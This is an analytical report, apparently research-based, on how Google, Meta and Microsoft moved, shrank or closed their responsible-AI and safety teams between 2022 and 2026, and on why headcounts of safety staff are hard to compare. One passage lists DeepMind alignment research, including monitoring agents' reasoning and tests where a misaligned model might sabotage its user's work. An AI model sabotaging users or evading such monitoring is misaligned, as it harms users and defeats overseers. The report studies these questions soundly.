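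According to a Chinese-language version from BTW Media, which has the most detail, RESIN had about 30 people and had carried out more than 500 reviews in the previous year. About 27 people therefore moved and about three stayed. The team had been doing roughly 17 reviews a year per person, or one every three weeks. If the three who stayed had inherited all of them, each would have had more than three a week. Either most of the reviewing moved with the 27, or Google began doing fewer or much quicker reviews. Brian Gabriel, a Google spokesperson, would not say how the company would manage the work, but said the aim was to bring it into an established trust and safety programme, and so strengthen responsible innovation and extend it across the company.

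The split may not have changed who headed the reporting line. RESIN had belonged to a compliance and integrity office in Global Affairs, and Digital Watch places the trust and safety team in Global Affairs too. The remit is more likely to have changed, because trust and safety focused on fighting abuse of Google's services. A reviewer who sees a project before launch can ask whether Google should build it at all, but someone who fights abuse usually starts with a product that already exists.

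There is still a reasonable case for the move. Google was adding generative AI to many of its products, and 30 people could not have followed all of them closely. Trust and safety was much larger. *Google trims jobs in trust and safety while others work* (The Star, March 2024) put a single group within it, trust and safety solutions, at about 250 people. Google was dismissing fewer than ten of them, under 4%, while asking others to be on standby over a weekend to deal with problematic answers from Gemini. The article does not say whether any former RESIN reviewers worked in that group.

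RESIN may also have been less independent before the split than it appears. In April 2023, Gizmodo's *Google merges DeepMind and Brain AI teams* relayed a Bloomberg report that employees who tested Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had called it "a pathological liar" and begged the company to hold off on launching it. According to Bloomberg, Google's leaders, including Gennai, overruled team members who wanted to hold it back. If that is right, the head of the review team had some influence over the launch and used it to let Bard go ahead.

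The measured drop in Google's safety staff depends on whether the count includes trust and safety. A count of RESIN alone would have fallen by 90%, while a count of both units would have fallen only by the number of people who left Google. Those who left included Gennai and Sara Tangdall, RESIN's lead ethics specialist for the AI Principles, who went to Salesforce. Neither count would cover all of Google's AI oversight, which also involved other teams and hundreds more people, according to BTW Media.

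### Into DeepMind in April 2024

In *Building for our AI future*, a note to staff, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Reuters' *Google consolidates its DeepMind and research teams amid AI push* (2024) dates the note to 18 April 2024. Pichai added that other responsibility teams had recently moved to trust and safety, where Google was investing more in testing AI. He didn't name those teams, but the timing is consistent with RESIN being one of them.

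Pichai's reason for moving the researchers resembles OpenAI's reason for merging Model Behavior into post-training. It also partly addressed a complaint from two years earlier, when Baker had described a push to keep the ethics team's research from leading to concrete changes in products.

The move did less to address Lemoine's complaint that product groups could ignore ethics staff. DeepMind builds the models, but other parts of Google turn them into products. Pichai addressed products separately, writing that Google was standardising launch requirements for AI features. Those requirements could matter more than which division the researchers work in, if product managers can't skip them, but Pichai did not say who would enforce them.

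The researchers also joined a laboratory under pressure to work faster, and safety staff who work close to model builders face the builders' deadlines too. In the same note, Pichai announced that more of the company's model-building teams would move into DeepMind to "accelerate" its progress. He said all the changes would simplify decisions and help the company work "better and faster".

Pichai did not say how many people were moving from Google Research to DeepMind, so it is unclear how much DeepMind's count of safety staff rose and Google Research's fell. Google Research's count may not have fallen to zero, because Pichai kept "applied science and society" as one of its main areas, and some of its researchers may still have studied AI's effects on people.

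### Out of DeepMind in August 2026

The 2026 move was part of a much larger reorganisation. On 5 August Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, stepped down as its chief executive to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and now reports to Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). In their messages to staff, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis give Kavukcuoglu responsibility for Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app, but do not mention the responsibility team.

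Later in August, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that the responsibility team would move to Global Affairs. She had seen the internal email announcing it, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also put the team at roughly 90 people and dated the wider reorganisation to early September.

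The team's duties included testing Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon, although the team's name suggests work on fairness and privacy. It also studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. At OpenAI, Preparedness did this kind of testing, and several teams shared the research on chatbot use.

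Team members feared that the move would make their research less independent and limit their access to the work of Gemini's developers, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, a summary of the Journal's report. With less access, they might not know which questions to ask about a new model. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and managers refused.

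Google denied that the move would affect its safety programmes. It told the Journal that many teams across the company worked on AI safety and responsibility, and that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would help them better inform the safety of its models and products.

Staff objected before the move, so their objections were predictions, but they deserve some weight because the people who run these tests know what access they need. The refused transfers are harder to interpret. They show that some employees wanted to stay in DeepMind enough to ask for a different job. But Google had an ordinary reason to refuse, because a team that loses its most worried members just before a move may be unable to do its work.

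The staff and an outside critic could mean different things by independence. Global Affairs makes Google's case to governments on how strictly they should regulate AI. If the team finds that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, that may be awkward for colleagues arguing for lighter rules. In DeepMind, the pressure would come from the launch schedule instead. Nolan reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google's next flagship model, was already months behind its June target, so a bad test result could have delayed it further.

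The move may therefore give the testers more independence from the people who build models but less from the people who lobby. The EU's Code of Practice covers only independence from the builders, since it favors keeping risk monitoring separate from research and product development. An executive in Global Affairs could meet that condition more easily than the head of DeepMind. The Code's reasoning does not help if the testers no longer know what the developers are doing.

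The change may also be smaller than it sounds, because DeepMind already had an executive in charge of both safety and policy work. Stanford's *Tom Lue*, a biographical page, gives Lue's title as vice president of Frontier AI Global Affairs at Google DeepMind, in charge of its legal, public policy, and frontier AI safety and governance teams. The page does not list the teams by name, so it is unclear whether the responsibility team was one of them. If it was, it already shared a boss with DeepMind's lawyers and policy staff, and the main change was that it left the laboratory.

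### Closer to the models or closer to each other

Google justified the 2024 move by saying it would bring responsibility staff closer to the models, and the 2026 move by saying it would bring them closer to other responsibility staff. Both aims are sensible, because researchers near the models can raise problems early, and researchers near one another can share tests and avoid duplicating work.

Google might have changed its mind for good reasons. By 2026 Gemini was in Search and many other products, so model testers may have benefited more from working with product reviewers. If trust and safety was still in Global Affairs, as it was in 2024, the move would put the two groups in one division. But Google could also have united them by moving the product reviewers into DeepMind, where both groups would have been close to the models. Its statement to the Journal, as quoted by Blueprint for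 Free Speech, does not explain why it chose Global Affairs instead.

Google gave much the same reason for moves in opposite directions, so that reason doesn't help an outsider judge whether safety work became stronger. Google could provide more useful information about the work itself, such as how many days before a launch the testers receive a model, whether they also get versions without the usual safeguards, and how often their findings have delayed or changed a release. If the testers' access and influence stayed the same or improved after September 2026, the staff's fears would look exaggerated, whatever division the team belonged to.

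### The alignment researchers who stayed in DeepMind

The 90 people were not all of Google's safety staff, or even all of DeepMind's. DeepMind also has an AGI Safety and Alignment Team, known as ASAT, led by Rohin Shah. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, call it the laboratory's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. They describe seven areas of research:

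- monitoring AI agents, including the reasoning that models write out before they answer;
- "deep alignment", which means changing how Google trains Gemini in ways that should also work for later models;
- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model;
- amplified oversight, or helping people and weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, which was also Superalignment's problem;
- alignment evaluations, such as realistic situations in which a badly aligned model might try to sabotage its user's work;
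- frontier safety, which covers Google's rules for severe risks and the assessments those rules require;
- causal alignment, a more theoretical study of the beliefs and goals of AI agents.

ASAT very probably stayed in DeepMind's research organisation. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) shows that it was recruiting there for all these areas. The reports on the August move name only the responsibility team, and they mention that some members of that team wanted to transfer to research teams that were staying. Both of ASAT's posts are from the month before the move, so they cannot confirm what happened to each of its parts afterwards.

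ASAT also has a different history from the responsible AI teams. DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016, well before the merger with Brain. Shah (2025), in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, wrote that ASAT evolved from two earlier teams, Alignment and Scalable Alignment. By 2024 it had two branches, AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety, according to Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. Shah wrote in 2025 that a lack of computing power was not holding back any of the team's projects, and that its biggest shortage was of people. His account, written to attract recruits, differs sharply from what Superalignment's members said about resources at OpenAI.

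Google's responsibility team did the weapons tests, so extreme harms were not left to the alignment teams. The two kinds of team differ more in their methods and in where they expect danger to come from than in how extreme the harms they study are. Much of ASAT's research is about models that might pursue harmful aims of their own, while the responsibility team's known work was about how people might misuse a model or how a model might harm its users.

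Even under this division, the teams' subjects overlap. Google's Frontier Safety Framework now covers harmful manipulation, and Shah and Farquhar credit an unnamed partner team with the research on how to test for it. That research is close to the responsibility team's studies of chatbots' psychological effects, so the responsibility team may have been the partner, though it could have been another group.

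Lists of DeepMind's safety teams do not always include responsibility staff. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside directory, lists interpretability, amplified oversight, frontier safety risk assessment and several other groups, but no responsibility team. A count based on that list would not have changed when the 90 people moved. Shah used a still narrower definition in 2025 when he compared Google's spending on technical AGI safety with a charity's. He left out other teams doing "clearly relevant research", such as robustness, and the AI governance team of Allan Dafoe, who was one of ASAT's leaders.

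Suppose ASAT had 60 members, an invented figure because published estimates vary with whom they include. A count of DeepMind's safety staff that included both teams would fall from 150 to 60 when the responsibility team moved, a drop of 60%. A count for the whole of Google would stay at 150, and a count that used Shallow Review's list would stay at 60. A headline saying that DeepMind had lost most of its safety staff would be accurate but misleading, because nobody in this example left the company or changed jobs.

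Frontier safety is the hardest part to count by team. In 2024, when Google published the first version of its framework, ASAT did much of the work itself. By July 2026 the work had expanded and was "spread across a huge number of teams across Google", in Shah and Farquhar's words. Google probably spends more hours on severe risks than it did in 2024, but many of the people doing this work are now on teams that no list of safety teams would include.

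## Meta's Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI teams

Meta broke up two teams whose job was to keep its products from doing harm. In September 2022 it closed Responsible Innovation, which advised on new products and features of all kinds. In November 2023 it broke up Responsible AI, which worked on fairness, privacy and similar questions in the company's AI systems. Both times Meta said that the staff would mostly continue the same kind of work elsewhere in the company. Meta has reorganised its AI staff several times since, and outsiders have almost no way to check whether the staff did so.

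### The closure of Responsible Innovation

Margaret Stewart, a Facebook vice president, set up Responsible Innovation in 2018 to help product teams "proactively surface and address potential harms to society" (quoted in Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). Its members included engineers and people with a background in ethics or civil rights. They advised the product teams and consulted academics, users and outside privacy specialists about new products and updates.

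The Wall Street Journal reported the closure on 8 September 2022. Taylor put the team at around two dozen people, while CNET's *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram* put it at around 20. Meta told the Journal that it remained committed to the team's goals and that most members would move to other roles, but it did not guarantee everyone a job. Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'* reported that Meta gave no reason for the change and that the team's leader, Zvika Krieger, had left earlier that year. Financial pressure may have contributed. In July Meta had reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had warned that teams were "going to shrink".

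Meta spokesman Eric Porterfield denied that the work had lost importance. He told CNET that Meta was placing experts in priority product areas and had "more people working on responsible innovation within product teams than two years ago". Android Central's *Meta is disbanding the team responsible for making its products more ethical* quoted the company as saying that former team members would join "more issue-specific teams".

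Porterfield's comparison could be true even if Meta had fewer people doing this work overall, because moving people out of a central team raises the number in product teams. Porterfield gave no figure for either date, but suppose that in 2020 Meta had 24 people in the central team and ten in product teams. If 20 of the 24 moved into product teams and four left the company, the product teams would have 30 people, three times as many as before, while the total would have fallen from 34 to 30.

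### How Responsible AI changed before it closed

Facebook created Responsible AI as a dedicated, multidisciplinary team inside its AI organisation to work on privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency. Most of what is known about the team's size comes from an October 2023 Business Insider report. According to the summary of that report in Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, the team started in 2020 with 30 people, grew to nearly 40 and then shrank to an estimated 25.

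The Daily Upside's *Meta Stamps Out Its Responsible AI Team* cited the same Business Insider report but wrote that the headcount had halved. A fall from 40 to 25 is 37.5%. Halving would require a peak of about 50 people or a final count of only 20. The figure of 25 is more specific than "halved", but it is an estimate and could easily be off by a few people.

Responsible AI's reporting line had also changed by then. In June 2022 Meta dissolved its central AI organisation, gave most of the AI systems back to product groups and moved Responsible AI to a team called Social Impact (Meta, 2022). Jerome Pesenti, who had run the central organisation, left the company that month. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, a commentary on the change, makes a case for central teams while a technology is new, because they make it easier to share lessons and set standards. Staff cuts at Responsible AI came after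 the move to Social Impact.

Its remit had also narrowed by the autumn of 2023, although it had kept the same name since 2020. One insider described the work as making sure "we don't break any laws or get sued again". Pesenti said the turn towards compliance had begun in 2022, and he thought it reasonable, although he acknowledged that not everyone on the team agreed. The team published more than 20 "system cards", which explain to the public how Facebook and Instagram choose what to recommend. But according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*, Business Insider called it "a shell of a team" after the layoffs and reported that it had little control over its own actions.

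### The break-up of November 2023

On 18 November 2023, Meta confirmed a report in The Information that it was dispersing its Responsible AI team. Reuters (2023) reported that most members would move to generative AI, the group that built products such as the Meta AI chatbot, and some to AI infrastructure. The team had about 25 people, so "most" could mean anywhere from 13 to 24.

Meta said it wanted these staff closer to the development of its core products and technologies. Google and OpenAI later gave much the same reason for moves of their own. Meta also promised that those joining generative AI would "continue to support relevant cross-Meta efforts on responsible AI development and use". It didn't specify how much of their time this would take, so the promise could cover someone who did this work full time or someone who attended a monthly meeting about it.

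Outside experts thought the move could make sense. In TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*, the analyst Kashyap Kompella saw "some logic" in placing ethics staff near engineers, because each group would learn the other's goals and constraints. He advises his clients to do this but also to keep separate oversight for risk, legal and compliance questions. Michael Bennett of Northeastern University suggested that Meta might expect new regulation to make legal compliance more urgent than advice from an ethics team, which fits Business Insider's earlier reporting on the team's last year.

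### What readers of the UK submission could infer

Three weeks before the break-up, Meta had described the team to the British government as if it would continue. Before its AI Safety Summit, the government had asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies in nine areas. It published links to the replies on 27 October 2023 in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), and expected the replies to help show how companies were putting their safety commitments into practice.

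In its reply, Meta (2023) wrote, "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team", and said the team worked on issues such as privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency. The table lists several conclusions a reader might have drawn from this and how well each held up.

| Conclusion | When the reply appeared | After 18 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta has a team called Responsible AI | Correct | Wrong |
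| The team is growing | Probably wrong, since it had reportedly shrunk to about 25 | Wrong |
| Meta employs people to work on fairness and privacy in AI | Correct | Probably still correct, by Meta's account |
| This team tests models for help with weapons | Not supported by the reply | Not supported by the reply |

The last row matters because the reply does describe such tests, which checked whether Llama 2, Meta's main language model at the time, could help people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Meta credited its wider testing of the model to groups of employees, contract workers and outside firms, and did not mention Responsible AI in that passage. The break-up may therefore have had no effect on the tests most relevant to a summit about severe risks.

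The statement about investment may have been true when Meta made it. A company that employs 25 people on a team is still investing in it, even if it used to employ 40, and the people who drafted the reply may not have known about the plan to disperse the team. Meta was not obliged to correct the statement later, however, and it was still online on 20 September 2024, when AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, collected its copy of the reply. For at least ten months, anyone who relied on Meta's reply alone would have counted a dispersed team as part of the company's safety staff.

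### The groups that received the staff

Meta kept reorganizing the part of the company that most of the former team joined. In May 2025 it divided its AI staff into an AI products team and a unit called AGI Foundations, which took over the Llama models. FAIR, its long-standing research laboratory, stayed separate. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* reported that the aim was to release products faster and that nobody would lose a job. A former Responsible AI researcher could have ended up in either group, and the outline Axios published included no safety unit.

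That structure lasted only weeks. By 1 July Zuckerberg had announced a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Jackson (2025), in *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*, counted eleven researchers hired from competitors, seven of them from OpenAI. In August the division's head, Alexandr Wang, split it into four teams, one each for the largest models, long-term research, products and infrastructure (Outlook Business, *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*). Again, no team was named after safety, although people in all four may have worked on it.

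Meta then cut 600 jobs from Superintelligence Labs in October 2025, possibly including those of some former Responsible AI members. By June 2026 it also had an Applied AI unit of 6,500 people, including skilled engineers it had drafted to label data. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reported that even the chief technology officer called that reorganisation "atrocious". If Meta could reassign engineers on that scale to work they hadn't chosen, its 2023 promise is poor evidence of what any individual was doing by 2026.

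### Risk reviews done by software

Meta also changed its product risk reviews, which are similar to the work Responsible Innovation used to do. For years, staff had carried out nearly all its privacy and integrity reviews, checking, for example, whether a new feature could harm children or spread false information. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

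Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and receives an "instant decision" with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The plans extended to sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people, according to TipRanks' *Meta plans to automate many of product risk assessments, NPR reports*. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human experts for "novel and complex issues". Both accounts could be right if about nine in ten reviews are routine, but then it matters a great deal who decides which ones are routine.

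Job cuts followed in October, in the same week as those at Superintelligence Labs. Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, told staff that the company needed fewer people now that technology could handle routine work. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reported that Meta did not specify how many roles it was cutting, while Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* put the number at more than 100. Meta also merged one of the affected teams into a newly named unit, Regulatory Compliance Programs, according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*.

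Even a task count is hard to interpret when a company automates reviews. Suppose a company does 10,000 reviews a year at an average of four hours each. That is 40,000 hours, or about 23 FTE if one person works 1,750 hours a year. Software then takes over 9,000 of the reviews and leaves people the 1,000 hard ones, which take 12 hours each. The task count falls 70%, to about 7 FTE, although the company reviews as many products as before. Whether the products become less safe depends on the quality of the software's decisions, which a staff count doesn't measure.

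### Who was responsible for safety in 2026

Meta eventually specified who was in charge, at least for the most severe risks. In April 2026 it renamed and expanded its rules for advanced models, according to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, gives the main duties to the Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to that officer. Together they decide how dangerous a model is before safeguards are applied, and either can then ask for more tests or stronger safeguards.

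The framework is less clear about who can approve a release. One passage lets either the director or the Chief AI Officer approve it, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The safest reading is that the director can delay a model but the Chief AI Officer can overrule the director. Wang was Chief AI Officer in 2025 and also led the team that built Meta's largest models. If one person still holds both jobs, that person makes the final safety decision while having a strong interest in releasing the model.

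The Chief AI Officer must also ensure that the director has enough people, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art" risk assessment. Meta gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many people count as enough. The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Fairness and privacy, which the Responsible AI team used to handle, come under Meta's wider governance, so the director's staff should not be treated as that team's successor.

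The names of the teams doing the work vary. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) lists its authors as the "MSL Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" and the "AI Security Team". An undated job advertisement, Meta's *AI Research Scientist*, is for a "Safety Alignment team" in the same division. These could be two, three or more units. The director's title is also uncertain. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety* calls the same executive the director of AI safety, of alignment, and of safety and alignment. She may or may not be the framework's Director of Alignment and Risk.

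The evaluation report is good evidence that Meta was doing substantial safety work by then. It is more than 100 pages long and covers dozens of tests. In one, attempts to get the model to answer forbidden requests succeeded 0.5% of the time, compared with 25.2% for the previous version. Meta also concluded that, without safeguards, the model might give substantial help to someone planning a catastrophic cyberattack. It released the model after adding safeguards it judged sufficient. The report has a short section on governance, which does not identify who made that decision, and no section on fairness or privacy.

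### Where the public trail ends

The last available information about where Responsible Innovation staff went is Porterfield's statement in September 2022. For Responsible AI staff, it dates from 18 November 2023 and includes two destinations but no names or numbers. An analyst can set a minimum and maximum for how many of these people still do safety work, but Meta has published nothing since that would show where in that range the true figure lies.

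Research papers sometimes help, because an outsider can look for a former team member's name on them. That doesn't work when a company credits a report to whole teams, as Meta did with its Muse Spark 1.1 report, which names one person as a contact. Papers help even less with people in product groups. An engineer who persuades colleagues to drop a harmful feature leaves no publication, and neither does one who has stopped raising such concerns because the team is behind schedule. The two may have the same job title, and only they and their managers know how they spend their time.

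Outsiders can more easily track people who arrive or leave as a group. In June 2026 Meta hired three founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that tests and secures AI systems. According to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026), two of the founders, Bo Li and Dawn Song, were to report to Nat Friedman, who had been running the products team, and the third, Sanmi Koyejo, to the head of FAIR. Because these managers ran products and research, a count of safety teams by name might have missed all of these safety specialists.

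On 2 October Meta said it was letting the Virtue AI staff go. A spokesman blamed clashing work styles and said that Superintelligence Labs remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk (Gold 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). The group stayed less than four months, so a count taken every January would show neither its arrival nor its departure. Journalists noticed both because the group had its own name. The 25 or so people from Responsible AI lost their team name in 2023, and their departures might go unreported if they all left Meta one at a time.

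## Microsoft's Ethics and Society team and its company-wide responsible-AI count

In March 2023 Microsoft closed Ethics and Society, a team that helped its product designers foresee harm from AI. Eight weeks later the company announced that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, and a year after that it reported over 400. When Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team, it said only that more people were doing such work in product teams than before. Microsoft, by contrast, published totals and said how many of these people worked on responsible AI full time, so it is possible to estimate what the totals measure.

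### What the team did for product teams

Microsoft has six AI principles, including fairness and transparency. Ethics and Society helped product teams apply them, while a separate department, the Office of Responsible AI, writes company-wide rules based on them. In Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a former Ethics and Society member told Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton that people would read the principles and say, "I don't know how this applies". The team showed them how, and wrote rules where there were none.

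The team described its staff in Microsoft's *Responsible Innovation* as user researchers, designers, engineers, psychologists and ethicists. It also published exercises for other developers. Microsoft's *Responsible innovation*, a guide to the exercises, describes a game called Judgment Call, in which players review a product from the point of view of someone it affects. For example, the designer of a face-recognition lock might have to write as a tenant the lock keeps shutting out.

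By 2022 the team was looking for risks in Microsoft's plan to put OpenAI's models into its products. It wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator. Testers had found that a prompt naming only an artist and a medium, such as painting, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". The team suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would sell an artist's work when someone searched for their name.

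Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a handful of countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made other changes, but the team evidently could not require the changes it wanted.

### From 30 people to none

Platformer broke the story of the closure on 14 March 2023, and other outlets relied on its report, including Fortune, which credited it in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023). According to Platformer, the team was largest in 2020, with roughly 30 people. A reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven, and on 6 March 2023 Microsoft told them it was eliminating the team. The closure was part of 10,000 layoffs across the company.

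Platformer did not report the team's size just before the October reorganisation. The fall from 30 to seven therefore covers about two years, and some of the 23 people who left the team may have gone before October. Most of the people on the team that month moved to other jobs at Microsoft.

The evidence of what managers told the team is unusually good because Platformer obtained audio of a meeting held after the October cut. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, said that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were putting very high pressure on staff to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Because of that pressure, he said, much of the team would move elsewhere. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he answered, "I don't think I will."

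Montgomery also told the team that it was "evolving" and would not be eliminated. He said more of the work would happen in the product teams, and the central team would hand over some of its responsibilities. About five months later, he led the call announcing its closure. He may have believed what he said in October, but the episode is a reason to be careful with a manager's promise that a shrinking team will survive.

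Microsoft gave a different explanation in *Reflecting on our responsible AI program*, published on 1 May 2023 by Natasha Crampton, who ran the Office of Responsible AI. She wrote that Microsoft had invested in the team behind its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models, and had moved former Ethics and Society members into user research and design teams. It then closed the rest of the Ethics and Society team, which affected seven people. She said that experience of which structures worked best had guided the decision.

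Crampton's figure for the team's final size supports Platformer's. Her reason is also compatible with Montgomery's, since a company can want to ship products quickly and also believe that ethics specialists work better inside product teams. But Montgomery's account is better evidence of why the change came when it did, because he was speaking privately to the people affected, while Crampton was writing after weeks of criticism.

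### What the full-time shares imply

According to Crampton, 129 of the nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI full-time, and for the rest it was "a core part of their jobs". In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), the first of the yearly reports it had promised in July 2023, Microsoft said that the total had grown by 16.6% in the second half of 2023, from 350 to over 400, which works out at about 408. Microsoft gave no exact number for full-time staff in the report, but said they were more than half of the total, which means at least 205 people.

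Microsoft did not publish how much time the others gave. The table shows the totals in full-time equivalents (FTE) if the others gave, on average, a tenth or half of their time. It treats "nearly 350" as 350.

| | May 2023 post | May 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone counted | 350 | About 408 |
| Full time | 129 | At least 205 |
| Others | 221 | At most 203 |
| FTE if the others give a tenth of their time | 151 | At least 225 |
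| FTE if the others give half their time | 240 | At least 307 |

If the others' average share of time stayed the same, the task count grew by at least 28% in the last row and 49% in the row above it, faster than the total Microsoft advertised. But if that share fell from half in 2023 to a tenth a year later, the task count could have fallen from 240 FTE to 225 while the total rose.

The number of full-time people grew by at least 76, while the total grew by about 58. People new to the count could explain the whole full-time increase only if some part-time people left. More likely, some part-time people became full time, as Crampton had said the company planned.

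Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) reported that the people Microsoft added to the team included existing employees. Some were probably Responsible AI Champions, whom senior leaders choose from their own departments to advise colleagues on the rules. Microsoft had more than 140 Champions by the time of the report, over 50 of whom had joined the programme in 2023. An engineer who becomes a Champion adds one to the total, however much or little new safety work they do.

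In *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, assumed that the 400 people amounted to about 300 full-time equivalents, which means that those who weren't full time gave roughly half their time. It compared this with an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees at Microsoft in March 2023 and concluded that at most 4% of the company's AI workforce worked on responsible AI.

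Four percent is a reasonable guess, but "at most" is too strong. Out of the same 7,133 employees, 205 FTE would be 2.9% and 408 would be 5.7%. Microsoft's total also includes people in sales and policy, who may not be among the 7,133. The group also points out that "responsibility" covers a wide range of topics, which is a better reason for caution. Someone who checks whether a product works for blind users could be one of the 400, so the figure is not comparable to a count of alignment researchers at another company.

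### Why the total can't be compared with the closed team

Microsoft's totals include everyone who contributes, whether for a few hours or full time, while the figure of 30 for Ethics and Society covers only the team's members. Comparing the seven lost jobs with the total of 350 people would make the closure look like a 2% cut. The seven are about 5% of the 129 full-time staff, and the team's 30 members in 2020 would have been nearly a quarter of that number.

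The October 2022 transfers lowered the team count but not necessarily the contributor count. Employees who moved to design teams could still be counted if responsible AI remained a core part of their job, and Microsoft has not said how much time a "core" part requires.

A lower threshold for counting staff would have produced a much larger number, since Microsoft wrote in 2024 that everyone at the company had a role in developing AI responsibly, and 99% of employees had completed a training course with a section on the subject. A higher threshold would have given 129. Microsoft chose a moderate threshold and deserves credit for publishing the full-time figure alongside its count. Bloomberg Law called the 400 people a "team" in its headline, although they worked in research, policy, engineering, sales and other departments and shared no manager below the top of the company.

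It is also hard to show that the total rose while the team shrank, because both published totals are from after the team's closure. The evidence for 2020 to early 2023 consists of two statements. Microsoft told Platformer that it had increased the number of people in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI over six years, and Crampton said that the total had grown since 2017. Neither gave an earlier figure. The growth is plausible, since Microsoft was adding AI to many products, but nobody outside the company can work out how large it was or compare it with the loss of the team.

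### The Office of Responsible AI

The Office of Responsible AI has existed since 2019 and outlasted Ethics and Society. It maintains the Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for building AI, and decides who is responsible for carrying them out. In 2023 Crampton reported to Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, so the office reported outside the product divisions. Smith and Scott lead the Responsible AI Council, a group of senior executives that oversees the work. Montgomery said Ethics and Society was shrunk because Scott and one other executive wanted to move quickly.

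The office also reviews what Microsoft calls Sensitive Uses. A product needs this review if its use or misuse could affect a person's legal status or opportunities in life, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 1,900 such cases since 2019, over 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. These are cases submitted for review. The number that led Microsoft to delay or abandon a product would better measure the office's authority.

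Ethics and Society did more than write rules, so the survival of the Office of Responsible AI doesn't show that the closed team's work continued. One employee told Platformer that the closure left a gap in the overall design of AI products. Microsoft later gave at least part of the team's work to other people. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes an engineering team that writes technical instructions and builds tools while the office drafts each new policy. That addresses the old complaint that designers could not tell how the principles applied to them. It is less clear whether anyone still works with designers to anticipate harms that no rule covers.

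### The argument for spreading responsibility

Crampton wrote that "a single team or a single discipline" would not have met Microsoft's objectives. She argued that the company had learned from its work on privacy, security and accessibility that engineers, researchers and policy staff all had to take part. It therefore put a senior leader in charge of responsible AI in each main business group and trained a network of Champions to help these leaders.

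The volume of work supports her. Microsoft's product teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases for expert advice in 2024, and nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026. Google's Responsible Innovation team completed about 17 reviews a year per person. At that rate, Microsoft would have needed nearly 80 reviewers in 2024 and about 150 by 2026. The two companies' reviews may not be alike, and Microsoft now uses software to match a product to the rules that apply to it. Even so, a team of 30 would probably have struggled to keep up.

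Microsoft could have spread the work without closing the central team, by training Champions and keeping Ethics and Society to advise them. It kept other specialist teams, including its AI Red Team, which attacks the company's models to find weaknesses and, as Microsoft notes, operates independently of product teams. The company evidently believes that some safety work should be kept separate from people working to launch deadlines. Designers in product teams, including those who had just moved from Ethics and Society, would also have faced the pressure Montgomery described.

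### What the later reports count

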